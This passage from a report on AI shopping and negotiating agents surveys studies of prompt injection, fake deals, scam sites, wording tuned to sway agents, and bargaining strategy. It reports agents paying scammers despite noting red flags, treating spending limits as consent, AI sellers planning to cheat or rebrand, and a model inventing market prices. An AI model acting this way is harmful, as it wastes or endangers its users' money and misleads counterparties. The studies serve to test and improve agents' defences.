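Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although a stronger prompt injection got Gemini to pay the dishonest business in some restaurant trials. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injections often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business, and invented awards or customer numbers worked especially well on the two small models.

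GPT-4o was therefore vulnerable to both plausible one-line cues and obvious fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models most influenced by ABxLab's sentences, whereas its successor, Sonnet 4.5, resisted the invented awards. The newer model may be more resistant in general, or crude boasts in capital letters may just be easier for it to recognise than an understated mention of an expert's recommendation.

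### Fake deals and fake shops in late 2026

Newer models still fall for some fraudulent offers. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine models. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought the fake deal. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. This was a columnist's own test, so it is better evidence that models differ than of how often agents waste money in real shops.

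Before Black Friday, several outlets warned about fake online shops. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) said agents often can't distinguish real shops from copies that scammers make with AI. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), the research behind such warnings came from two companies, Spokeo and Podqi. Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands, but this doesn't show that agents buy from them.

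Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Focal News gives a higher figure of over 18%, but that figure also counts invalid websites.

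The Podqi study shows that a chatbot can send a shopper to a bad shop, but it doesn't test what an agent does once it arrives. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by rebuilding 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, and giving agents ordinary tasks on them. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied YouTube sponsorships.) The *ScamWorld* team also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way to check that agents weren't refusing everything.

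Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna completed the payment or other harmful step on 11% of the scam sites. The rate was 18% with Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% with Kimi K3 and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On legitimate sites, the agents completed at least 94% of the tasks. These are recent models, but some, such as Haiku, are their makers' cheaper ones, and the strongest models might do better.

Agents went along with 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. This may be because developers trained models hard against phishing, while paying is a normal part of shopping.

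The belief-action gap appears here too. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether each site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those they had earlier gone ahead with. In 45% of successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before acting. One agent noted that a site required 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100, and then paid.

When agents expressed concern but went ahead anyway, the reason they gave most often was the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. This is a mistake, because setting a limit doesn't mean accepting the website's terms. For example, a user who allows $500 for a rental deposit hasn't agreed to send it to a private individual who won't count it towards the rent.

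A one-sentence warning that some websites might be scams cut the scams' success rate by 24 percentage points in the three models tested. It also cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 3 points, a much smaller loss than the warning caused in Robinson and colleagues' experiments. Telling the agents that the payments were real changed almost nothing, so they hadn't fallen for the scams merely because they thought it was a test.

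Invented reviews and security seals don't seem to have helped the scammers. When the researchers removed them, agents fell for slightly more scams, though the difference could be chance. But the sites were easier to recognise than many real scams, which may look normal until the order fails to arrive. The researchers made sure that each site showed a warning sign before payment, and they had to add it themselves on about half of the sites.

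### Generative engine optimisation

For years, companies have edited their web pages to rank higher in search engines. Generative engine optimisation is the same practice aimed at AI systems that answer questions or recommend products. It can be harmless, as when a dealer lists a laptop's memory size because agents keep looking for it, but it can also mean testing sentences until one makes agents choose a worse laptop.

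Small edits to a product description can be enough to influence a shopping agent. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI agent a product's details and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on the buyer's model. The new text made no clear difference in three-quarters of the cases, but in one case it added 23.6 points.

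A seller who measures price-equivalents can choose wording more systematically. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine possible cues for each of five pairs of headphones, picked the best cue for each pair, and measured it again in fresh trials. The winning cues were worth 22% of the price on average, compared with an average of 9% across all nine cues. On a $400 laptop, those values would be about $89 and $36, and the seller would need only a few thousand cheap queries to find the best cue.

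All five winners were recommendations from experts or engineers. The researchers assumed that every cue was true, but a dishonest seller could run the same search and use the winning sentence even if it were false.

Some sellers may also tailor what they show to the individual buyer. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes pop-up messages that a language model writes to fit the user's goal. A dealer who knows that the agent needs 20 laptops for an office could mention those details in its pitch.

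### What happens when agents stop believing a cue

Once a cue works on agents, more sellers will use it, and it will become less informative. Suppose half of all laptops are reliable, and a reliable one is worth $100 more to the user. At first, only real best-sellers carry a "best seller" label, and they make up 40% of the reliable laptops and 10% of the unreliable ones. A laptop with the label is then 80% likely to be reliable, versus 40% without it, so the label is worth paying $40 for.

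Suppose half of the sellers whose laptops aren't best-sellers add the "best-seller" label anyway. A laptop with the label is then 56% likely to be reliable, and one without it is 40% likely, so the label is worth $16. If every seller adds it, it is worth nothing. An agent that learned to pay $40 for the label would keep overpaying until someone changed the model or its instructions.

A developer could respond by making the agent ignore the label, but sellers would then have a reason to switch to another cue, such as an expert's recommendation, and the problem could recur. Sellers can also attack one another. Buecheler and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, in which text on web pages made AI search assistants promote one product and discredit its rivals. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more did, the assistants recommended all their products less.

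Discounting a cue can also lead honest sellers to withhold true information. At equal price, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a product marked "only a few left in stock" just 19% of the time. A dealer who discovers this will leave the sentence out even when it is true, and a user who needs 20 laptops may learn only after ordering that the dealer has six. An agent could avoid this by asking for the stock level directly and using the answer only to judge whether the dealer can deliver the order.

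Sellers can't always rely on what they learn about a model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference in ACES switched from the bottom row to the top, and products' market shares changed considerably. An optimised listing can therefore stop working when a model is updated, though a seller with automated tests could soon write another.

Agents that learn to ignore slogans may rely more on ratings, which are harder for sellers to change. But that would also make ratings more valuable to sellers. In ACES, an extra 0.1 stars was worth a price increase of about 25% with Gemini, a third with Claude and 67% with GPT-4.1. A dealer who could no longer win with "our best-selling model" would have equally strong reasons to provide better laptops and to buy fake reviews.

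## Reading a counterparty in negotiation

Every buyer sees the same listing, but in a negotiation the dealer replies to one agent and adjusts his price according to what it writes. He is trying to work out how much the user would pay while the agent tries to work out how low he will go.

### What each side has reason to hide

The most useful thing to know about a counterparty is usually its reservation price, the worst price at which it would still make the deal. The user's is $520 per laptop. If the dealer's is $380, any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and they are bargaining over how to split the $140 difference. The dealer could hold out for $515 if he learned her limit, and the agent could hold out for $385 if it learned his. So each side gains by hiding its limit, and may gain more by claiming a tougher one.

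Each side also cares about some terms more than others. Suppose a second year of warranty is worth $30 per laptop to the user and costs the dealer $10, while payment on delivery is worth $15 to the dealer and costs the user $5. If they trade these terms, she gains $25 and he gains $5. They can find this trade only by revealing something about what they want, but a dealer who learns how much she values the warranty may charge her $28 for it. He may also pretend to care about something trivial so that he can concede it later and ask for a favour in return.

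Deadlines work similarly. If the dealer has to clear his warehouse by the end of the month, he will probably accept less on the 30th than on the 10th, so he has reason not to mention his deadline. He also has reason to give the user one, for example by claiming that a school wants an answer by Friday. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, pairs of models bargained 9,840 times over supply contracts, and their prompts included how much each side would lose from delay. Those settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. An agent may have to ask for delivery by Monday, but it doesn't have to mention that the user has new staff starting that day and no other supplier.

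Models can easily give such facts away. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to negotiate. Before training, when the model was a buyer in one simulated market, 62% of its opening messages revealed its reservation price or budget, and its first offers averaged 96% of its limit. For the user's laptops, that would be an opening offer of about $497. After training, the model had almost stopped revealing its limit, and its first offers averaged 36% of that limit, or about $188 for the laptops.

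### A bluff about the lowest price

Suppose the agent thinks the dealer's lowest price is equally likely to be $380, $420 or $460, and the dealer writes, "I can't go below $460." A dealer whose lowest price really is $460 always says this. A dealer at $420 says it 60% of the time and a dealer at $380 says it 40% of the time, perhaps because some dealers dislike lying or fear that the agent will walk away.

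The three prices were equally likely to start with, so Bayes' rule makes their new probabilities proportional to 0.4, 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Now suppose the agent can make only one offer, and the dealer accepts anything at or above his lowest price. The expected gain from an offer is the chance that he accepts it times what the user would save compared with her $520 limit:

| Price | Chance that it is his lowest, before the claim | After the claim | Expected gain from offering it, before the claim | After the claim |
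|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380 | 0.33 | 0.2 | $46.67 | $28 |
| $420 | 0.33 | 0.3 | $66.67 | $50 |
| $460 | 0.33 | 0.5 | $60 | $60 |

The best offer rises from $420 to $460, even though the agent knows the claim may be false. If the dealer would have accepted $420, his bluff earns him an extra $40 per laptop, or $800 for all 20.

This gives the cheaper dealers a reason to bluff more often. If every dealer makes the claim, the agent learns nothing from it, so the probabilities stay at one third each and the agent goes back to offering $420. A dealer whose lowest price really is $460 then loses the sale, although he and the user would both have gained from a price of $490. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 proof by Myerson and Satterthwaite that no bargaining procedure that people would willingly join can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through when both sides' limits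 are private.

The agent needs an accurate estimate of how often dealers bluff. With the rates above, an agent that takes the claim into account gains an average of $73.33 per laptop, compared with $66.67 for one that ignores it, a difference of about $133 on the order. But if every dealer bluffs while the agent still assumes rates of 40% and 60%, it pays $460 every time and ends up about $133 worse off than if it had ignored the claims. If both cheaper types bluff equally often, the agent should switch to $460 only if that rate is below 75%.

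An agent will rarely know these rates for a dealer it has never met, but it can look for evidence that he doesn't control, such as what other dealers charge for the same laptop. It can also test the claim with a lower offer. If it offers $430 and expects the two cheaper types to refuse 30% of the time in the hope of getting more, a refusal raises the probability that his lowest price is $460 from 50% to 77%. A refusal is stronger evidence than his claim because a dealer at $380 who turns down $430 risks losing a $50 profit. This works only if the agent might walk away, because a dealer loses nothing by refusing if the agent always comes back with a better offer.

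### Opponent modelling

Computer scientists worked on opponent modelling, or estimating what the other side wants, long before language models could bargain. Zeng and Sycara used Bayesian learning for this in 1998, and Hindriks and Tykhonov applied it in 2008 to negotiations over several issues. In the standard design, one component makes offers, another decides when to accept, and both use the opponent model. Most of these programs learned only from the numbers in the other side's offers.

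Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, use a language model to add the messages. Their method has four steps:

1. The program lists hypotheses about the other party. Each hypothesis *h* gives a weight to every issue and a score to every option.
2. The language model converts each message into a short record, *z*, of what the speaker favours or opposes.
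3. The program calculates how probable that record and the accompanying offer, *d*, would be under each hypothesis.
4. It updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d, z) ∝ P(d | h) · P(z | h) · P(h)

If the message states that an issue is important, P(z | h) is the share of the total weight that *h* gives to that issue. For offers, the program assumes that the other party starts out demanding and concedes gradually, so that in each round it aims for a deal of some value u′. A hypothesis gains support when the offer would be worth about that much under it:

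P(d | h) ∝ exp[−(U(d, h) − u′)² / 2σ²]

U(d, h) is the value of the offer to the other party if *h* is true, and σ sets how much deviation from the target the program allows.

Suppose the agent considers two types of dealer equally likely. One cares mostly about price (weights of 0.6 for price, 0.3 for prompt payment and 0.1 for avoiding a long warranty), and the other cares mostly about prompt payment (0.3, 0.6 and 0.1). The dealer writes that payment on delivery is important to him. A dealer of the second type is twice as likely to say this, so the probability that he is that type rises from 50% to 67%.

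He then offers a middling price with payment on delivery and no extra warranty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the price scores 0.5 for him and the other two terms score 1. The package is worth 0.7 to a price-minded dealer and 0.85 to a cash-minded one. If the agent expects him to aim for 0.85 at this stage and σ is 0.15, the offer is about 1.65 times as likely to come from a cash-minded dealer. The probability that he is cash-minded rises to 77%, and the agent can reasonably offer payment on delivery in return for a lower price.

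Konishi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 in simulated talks among six parties about building a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. When every party used the method, all six agreed in 62% of 500 runs. They agreed in 56% when the programs learned from offers alone, and in 37% when the language models had no opponent model. The rate was 32% when a language model estimated the others' scores without the Bayesian steps. So most of the improvement came from having a structured opponent model, and reading the messages added a little more.

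The method would need changes before it could handle the dealer's bluff. Konishi and colleagues assume that what people say is broadly truthful, and they don't estimate reservation prices. They suggest giving a message less weight when it doesn't fit the speaker's offers. In the laptop example, a dealer who claimed to need payment on delivery but readily traded it away would lose credibility.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, use a similar method on conversations in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. A language model scores how well the conversation fits each of the six possible orders of priority. Cui and Lin measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. Their system scored 0.085, and a much larger model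 that received only a prompt scored 0.194. Giving all six orders equal probability would score 0.139.

They then trained a small model to imitate the system and to write down its probabilities before each move. It scored 0.114. On 67 of 116 turns where it had to make a decision and its leading guess was right, its move didn't follow from its stated beliefs. This is the belief-action gap again, but a developer can see it here because the probabilities appear next to the move.

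### Mistaking one's own priorities for the dealer's

Most agents have no separate opponent model and rely on the language model's own reading of the conversation. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how good that reading is. Models from two families held 160 five-issue negotiations about job offers and supplier contracts. Each side had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it. The researchers then froze the transcripts and asked a model, in one negotiator's position, what the other negotiator had wanted.

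The model correctly identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its estimates of the partner's limit were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. This is a large error, especially since both sides' limits were always 30% of their maximum, so an agent that assumed its partner's limit was the same as its own would have been about right. The model's stated confidence didn't help in spotting mistakes, averaging 0.54 when its answer about the top priority was right and 0.52 when it was wrong.

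One source of error was projection, the assumption that other people want what you want. Li and colleagues showed the same transcript to a reader who had taken no part in the negotiation and changed only that reader's own payoffs, which should not have affected the reader's answer. When these payoffs matched the partner's, the reader named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time. When they were the reverse of the partner's, accuracy was 51.6%. With unaltered payoffs, it was 53.8%, so most of the 15-point difference came from readers who happened to be right because their payoffs matched the partner's.

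A little projection can be sensible, because people's own tastes are some evidence of what similar people like. But a buyer and a seller are in different positions. Suppose the user cares most about the delivery date and her agent assumes the dealer does too. The agent might offer him a later date in return for a discount, when he would have given a bigger discount for payment on delivery.

Other changes had less effect. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firm tone instead of an accommodating one, with the same offers, changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change the reported top priority, although readers expected a senior partner to hold out for slightly more.

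Every negotiation also included one issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. The agents failed to settle on the option both sides preferred in 76.6% of their deals, about as often as if they had picked at random from the deals both would accept. In the laptop example, an agent would make this mistake if it accepted a later delivery date as a concession to a dealer who wants the laptops out of his warehouse this week. Human negotiators often make this mistake too, assuming that any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

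Dishonesty doesn't explain much of this. The agents left 21.6% of the available joint value unclaimed when their instructions allowed them to misstate their priorities, and 19.5% when they had to be honest. An agent may therefore do better by asking the dealer which delivery date he would prefer. Li and colleagues also suggest making an agent write down a guess about its partner before it sees its own payoffs, though they haven't tested this. Their study used a single model for all the reading, so other models may project more or less.

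### Knowing what the other side wants

If an agent's main problem were misreading its counterparty, telling it what the counterparty wanted should get it a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by having two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car contract with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's preferences, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition.

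In the results, 0 is the worst contract a party could accept and 1 is its ideal:

| Who had the other side's preferences | Buyer's average result | Seller's average result | Negotiations with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing the other side's preferences didn't reliably help the side that knew them. When only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The buyer's gain is too large to plausibly be chance, but the seller's loss could be, so it is safer to conclude that the seller gained nothing than that the information hurt.

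By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the preferences that informed buyers attributed to the other side in their reasoning were correct. But the agents used this knowledge poorly. Sellers tended to move towards whatever they thought the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different interiors, for example, sellers who gave way got about the same price as those who didn't.

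Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The agents could describe a sensible exchange for one turn, but the next offer often didn't build on it.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that when only one side knew both sides' limits (their reservation prices), the side with less information came out ahead in all five models they tested, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a buyer got 53% of the available gains when neither side knew the other's limit, but only 32% when it alone knew both. The uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, because it didn't know where that limit was.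 The informed side opened more softly and conceded more. It may have settled early because it could see that a deal was possible.

These agents were bargaining with copies of themselves, so changing one side's behaviour also changed the other's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* with a test called TERMS-Bench. Each agent haggles over a price with a program whose reservation price, urgency and attitude (from conciliatory to aggressive) are hidden. Formulas determine the program's offers, and a language model only puts them into words. Because the researchers know the formulas, they can calculate how well an ideal negotiator would do.

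In a test of 13 models over 1,800 negotiations each, 12 reached a deal at least 95% of the time when one was possible, and almost no model agreed to a deal when none was worthwhile. But those 12 models' average share of the available gains ranged from 52% (Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro) to 69% (Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-4o mini, the 13th model, got 19%, less than a simple rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the counterparty but ranked only ninth by share of the gains.

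All 13 models got 1 to 6 percentage points less when the program's messages contained honest clues to its attitude than when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them negotiate less steadily. If so, a dealer might get a better price from an agent just by being pleasant.

In one version, the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the program's hidden traits. This closed only 1% of the gap to ideal play for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another version, the models received the traits themselves, which helped both of them much more, though GPT-4o mini barely improved even then. The stronger models could therefore use a definite fact about the other side but gained little from accurate probabilities, and an agent negotiating with a real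 dealer will usually have only probabilities.

This seems to contradict the finding that agents did worse when they knew the other side's limit. The difference may come from the counterparty. The program in TERMS-Bench moves towards its limit by formula, so an agent that knows the limit can wait for the program to reach it. An uninformed language model may keep making aggressive demands, and the informed agent gives in to them. Nobody appears to have tested the same model against both kinds of counterparty.

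Predicting what the other side will do next may be more useful than knowing what it wants. Hua and colleagues trained a small model on examples that stated what the counterparty valued and how it would probably respond. It scored 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.500 for a model trained on the same kind of negotiations without these statements. Versions of the model that predicted the next move more accurately also tended to get better deals, while accuracy about preferences was barely related to how good the deals were. This makes sense in a price negotiation, where the buyer already knows that the dealer wants more money but can't easily tell whether he would walk away from $430.

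Asking the untrained model to write out its guesses about the counterparty lowered its average result from 0.454 to 0.353. The model was small, so a larger one might do better.

### Anchoring on the first price

In the car negotiations, the first price anyone mentioned strongly predicted the final price, while how much each side cared about price predicted it only weakly. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which a negotiator starts from the first number it sees and doesn't move far enough from it.

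Some of that link between opening and final prices could be reasonable. An opening price is evidence of what the other side expects, and a car with a luxury interior would both start and finish at a higher price. Researchers would have to set the opening price at random and keep everything else the same to show how much of the link is a mistake. Still, if the agents had pursued their own priorities, the final price should have been more strongly linked to those priorities.

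The side that opens can take advantage of anchoring. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, a seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained one opened at $150, turned down $250 and bought the item for $190. Training changed more than the first offer, so the lower price can't be credited entirely to the low opening.

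Training also taught the model to justify its offers with market prices, some of which it made up because it had no market data. A shopping agent can look up what similar laptops cost, so it doesn't need to invent prices. Real prices also give it an anchor that the dealer didn't choose. When Zhang and colleagues based their test on the price histories of 831 Amazon products and showed the agents a reference price, the stronger models tended to do better than before. An agent could therefore set its opening offer and target before it reads the dealer's first price.

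### Project Deal

The experiments described above used imaginary goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

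Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

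The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't find out that another agent would have got $65 for it.

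Project Deal is good evidence that some models bargain better than others, but not that they do so by reading the other side better. Opus and Haiku differ in many ways, including how they set prices, how long they hold out and how well they find buyers. The researchers didn't measure what the agents believed about one another. In one example, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku listed it at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The listing prices, set before any buyer had written, account for $20 of that $30 difference.

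The researchers could have isolated the effect of reading the counterparty by using the same model for everyone and giving only some agents an accurate estimate of the other side's lowest or highest price. They had collected the sellers' minimum prices in the interviews, so they could also have asked the agents to guess those prices.

A stronger model may not win against every opponent either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, stronger models created more value for the two sides combined, but the company that made a model was a better guide than its strength to who got the larger share. When buyer and seller used the same model, the buyer's share averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Both models in Project Deal were Anthropic's, so that experiment couldn't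 have detected a difference between companies.

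## Procurement: supplier records, verification and repeated dealing

A company that buys laptops every quarter will probably deal with the same dealer again, while the user who buys 20 laptops may never do so. The company also usually has rules about how to choose a supplier. Repeat business and these rules change what suppliers gain from what they write, so an agent that buys for an organisation should expect suppliers to have somewhat different motives.

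### How organisations buy

Suppose the user's company needs 500 refurbished laptops. It writes down its requirements, invites suppliers to bid, and scores each bid by a published rule that weights quality at 60% and price at 40%.

Suppliers can learn from a company's written requirements what it wants and also what it forgot to ask for. For example, a company buying 500 laptops might not mention installing its software, which every laptop turns out to need. One supplier bids $400 per laptop and another bids $430. The company accepts the lower bid, and after it signs, that supplier charges $65 per laptop for installation, while the other would have charged $20. The lower bid therefore costs $465 per laptop instead of $450, or $7,500 more in total.

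The first supplier may have noticed the gap and bid low to win the contract, knowing that the company couldn't easily switch later. Or it may have had lower costs or made a mistake. If the agent asks every bidder to price the most likely changes before the company chooses, it doesn't have to work out which explanation is right.

A scoring rule also gives suppliers a reason to tailor their wording to it. If the rule awards ten points for a description of how the supplier tests batteries, every serious bidder will include a confident one, probably in the rule's own words. This isn't dishonest, because the company published the rule so that bidders would respond to it. But the description is then weak evidence that anyone tests the batteries. The company would learn more by awarding the points for test results on laptops it picked itself. It should decide this before publishing the rule, because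 an agent that distrusts one bidder usually can't deduct points for a reason the rule doesn't include.

Companies also keep an audit trail, which is a record of bids, messages and approvals. If a supplier promises a delivery date in writing, the company can use that as evidence in a dispute, so a false promise is riskier in writing than over the phone. Suppliers know this and may choose vaguer words, such as "We aim to deliver within ten days", which commits them to very little.

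The agent may have several principals who want different things. The office manager wants the laptops by Monday, finance wants a low price, and IT wants a single model it can repair. A supplier could tell the agent that IT has already agreed to a more expensive model, or offer finance 20% off a list price the supplier raised last month. The agent can ask IT about the first claim and compare the second offer with other suppliers' prices. The agent's task is harder if the office manager prefers a supplier because a friend works there. The company then has to tell the agent who decides what.

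### Why future orders keep suppliers honest

Suppose a supplier makes $2,500 on an honest order of 100 laptops, and could save another $3,000 by fitting worse batteries. If the company notices, it never orders again. If *q* is the chance that each honest order leads to another, the supplier's expected profit from all future orders is:

$2,500 · q / (1 − q)

When *q* is 0.9, future orders are worth $22,500, so cheating pays only if the company has less than about a 13% chance of noticing. When *q* is 0.5, they are worth $2,500, and the supplier gains by cheating even if the company is certain to notice.

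The prospect of future orders can therefore keep a completely selfish supplier honest, but only while the supplier still expects those orders. The agent should be more careful near the end of a contract, when the supplier is about to close, or when an order is unusually large. On an order 20 times the normal size, using worse batteries would save the supplier $60,000, far more than its reputation is worth.

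Some evidence suggests that real sellers behave this way. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site. Some of those sellers may have planned to cheat before leaving, while others may just have neglected a failing business.

### What a delivery record shows

A record of kept promises is evidence of how a supplier will behave next time. Suppose half of all suppliers are reliable and deliver on time 95% of the time, and the other half are careless and deliver on time 70% of the time. If a supplier has delivered all of its last ten orders on time, Bayes' rule gives:

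P(reliable | ten on time) = 0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.70¹⁰) = 0.955

If one delivery out of ten is late, the probability that the supplier is reliable is 72%, and if two are late, it is 24%. One late delivery should therefore lower trust noticeably without ending it, especially if the supplier warned the company early.

This record is better evidence of competence than of intentions, because the supplier may have had nothing to gain by delivering late. A supplier shows more about its intentions when it keeps to its agreed price during a shortage, even though it could sell the laptops elsewhere for more.

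A good record can even make it more likely that a supplier is planning to cheat. Suppose 10% of suppliers deliver small orders as reliably as anyone but cheat on the first large one, and the rest are evenly split between reliable and careless. After ten small orders arrive on time, the chance that the supplier will cheat on a large one rises from 10% to 17.5%. The record nearly rules out carelessness, but it can't distinguish an honest supplier from one waiting to cheat. So the company shouldn't pay for a very large order in advance just because the small ones went well.

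Fake reviews make ratings less informative because they can give a bad supplier a perfect record. In the earlier case with only reliable and careless suppliers, if 30% of the careless ones buy fake reviews that give them ten perfect ratings, a supplier with ten perfect ratings is only 65% likely to be reliable, instead of 95.5%. Fake reviews don't affect the company's own delivery log, so an agent should give it more weight than public ratings.

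A supplier can also escape a bad record by trading under a new name. The agent can look for a familiar address, director or bank account, but it will still miss some renamed suppliers. A supplier with no record is therefore somewhat riskier than one known to be an honest newcomer. A small trial order lets a newcomer build a record without risking much of the company's money.

### A simulated market with ratings and deposits

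Lei and colleagues tested whether AI sellers would exploit these weaknesses. In their simulation, ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who advertised a poor product as good could make $6, instead of the $4 from selling a good one, while the buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

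The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt. Sixty-three percent planned to drop a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 43 percent planned to cheat in the first rounds, before any ratings were visible.

These were only plans. In the sales themselves, sellers advertised a poor product as good about 13% of the time, much less often than they could have. The buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller that knew this and cared only about profit would have cheated every time. But the sellers were told in their instructions that buyers might not buy everything, so they may have thought that ratings mattered. The simulation is better evidence that models can spot the weaknesses of a rating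 system than it is of how well ratings work.

In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. Like the warranties discussed earlier, the deposit costs an honest seller little. The share of falsely advertised products fell to 3%, sellers' profits rose by 32%, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. The deposits made little difference to cheating when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war.

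Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller makes less from a false claim than from an honest good product once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. But that compares single products, and a seller had $18 to spend on production each round, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. If deposits didn't come out of that budget, buyers would have to challenge about 53% of false claims to make cheating less profitable than honesty. The researchers ran each version only five times, with one old model, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

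### Claims that a buyer can check

A deposit helps only if someone can find out whether the claim was true. Companies have several ways to do this, and each suits a different kind of claim:

| Check | What it can show | How a supplier can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | That a product or process met a standard on a certain date | Forge it, or show one for a different product |
| References | How the supplier treated earlier customers | Name only the satisfied ones |
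| Samples | The quality of goods that already exist | Send the best ones |
| Staged payment | Whether the supplier keeps a promise, before the company pays in full | Cut corners on something that fails after the last payment |

Most of these tricks depend on the supplier choosing the evidence. The agent can confirm a certificate with the body that issued it, ask for a list of all recent customers and choose whom to contact, and pick the samples at random. If 30% of the laptops have bad batteries, ten random tests will find at least one 97% of the time. If only 5% are bad, ten tests will find one just 40% of the time, so occasional faults, unlike widespread cheating, can easily escape a small sample.

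Staged payment instead changes what the supplier gains by cheating. Suppose the company holds back $80 of each laptop's $400 price until the laptop passes a test. Fitting a worse battery saves the supplier $30, so cheating loses money on average if the test catches bad batteries more than 37.5% of the time.

An agent that can check a claim has much less need to guess why the supplier made it. An accurate battery test gives the same result whether the supplier is kind, greedy or careless. Motives matter most for claims the agent cannot check, such as a promise to provide spare parts in three years.

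### Models that buy from dishonest suppliers

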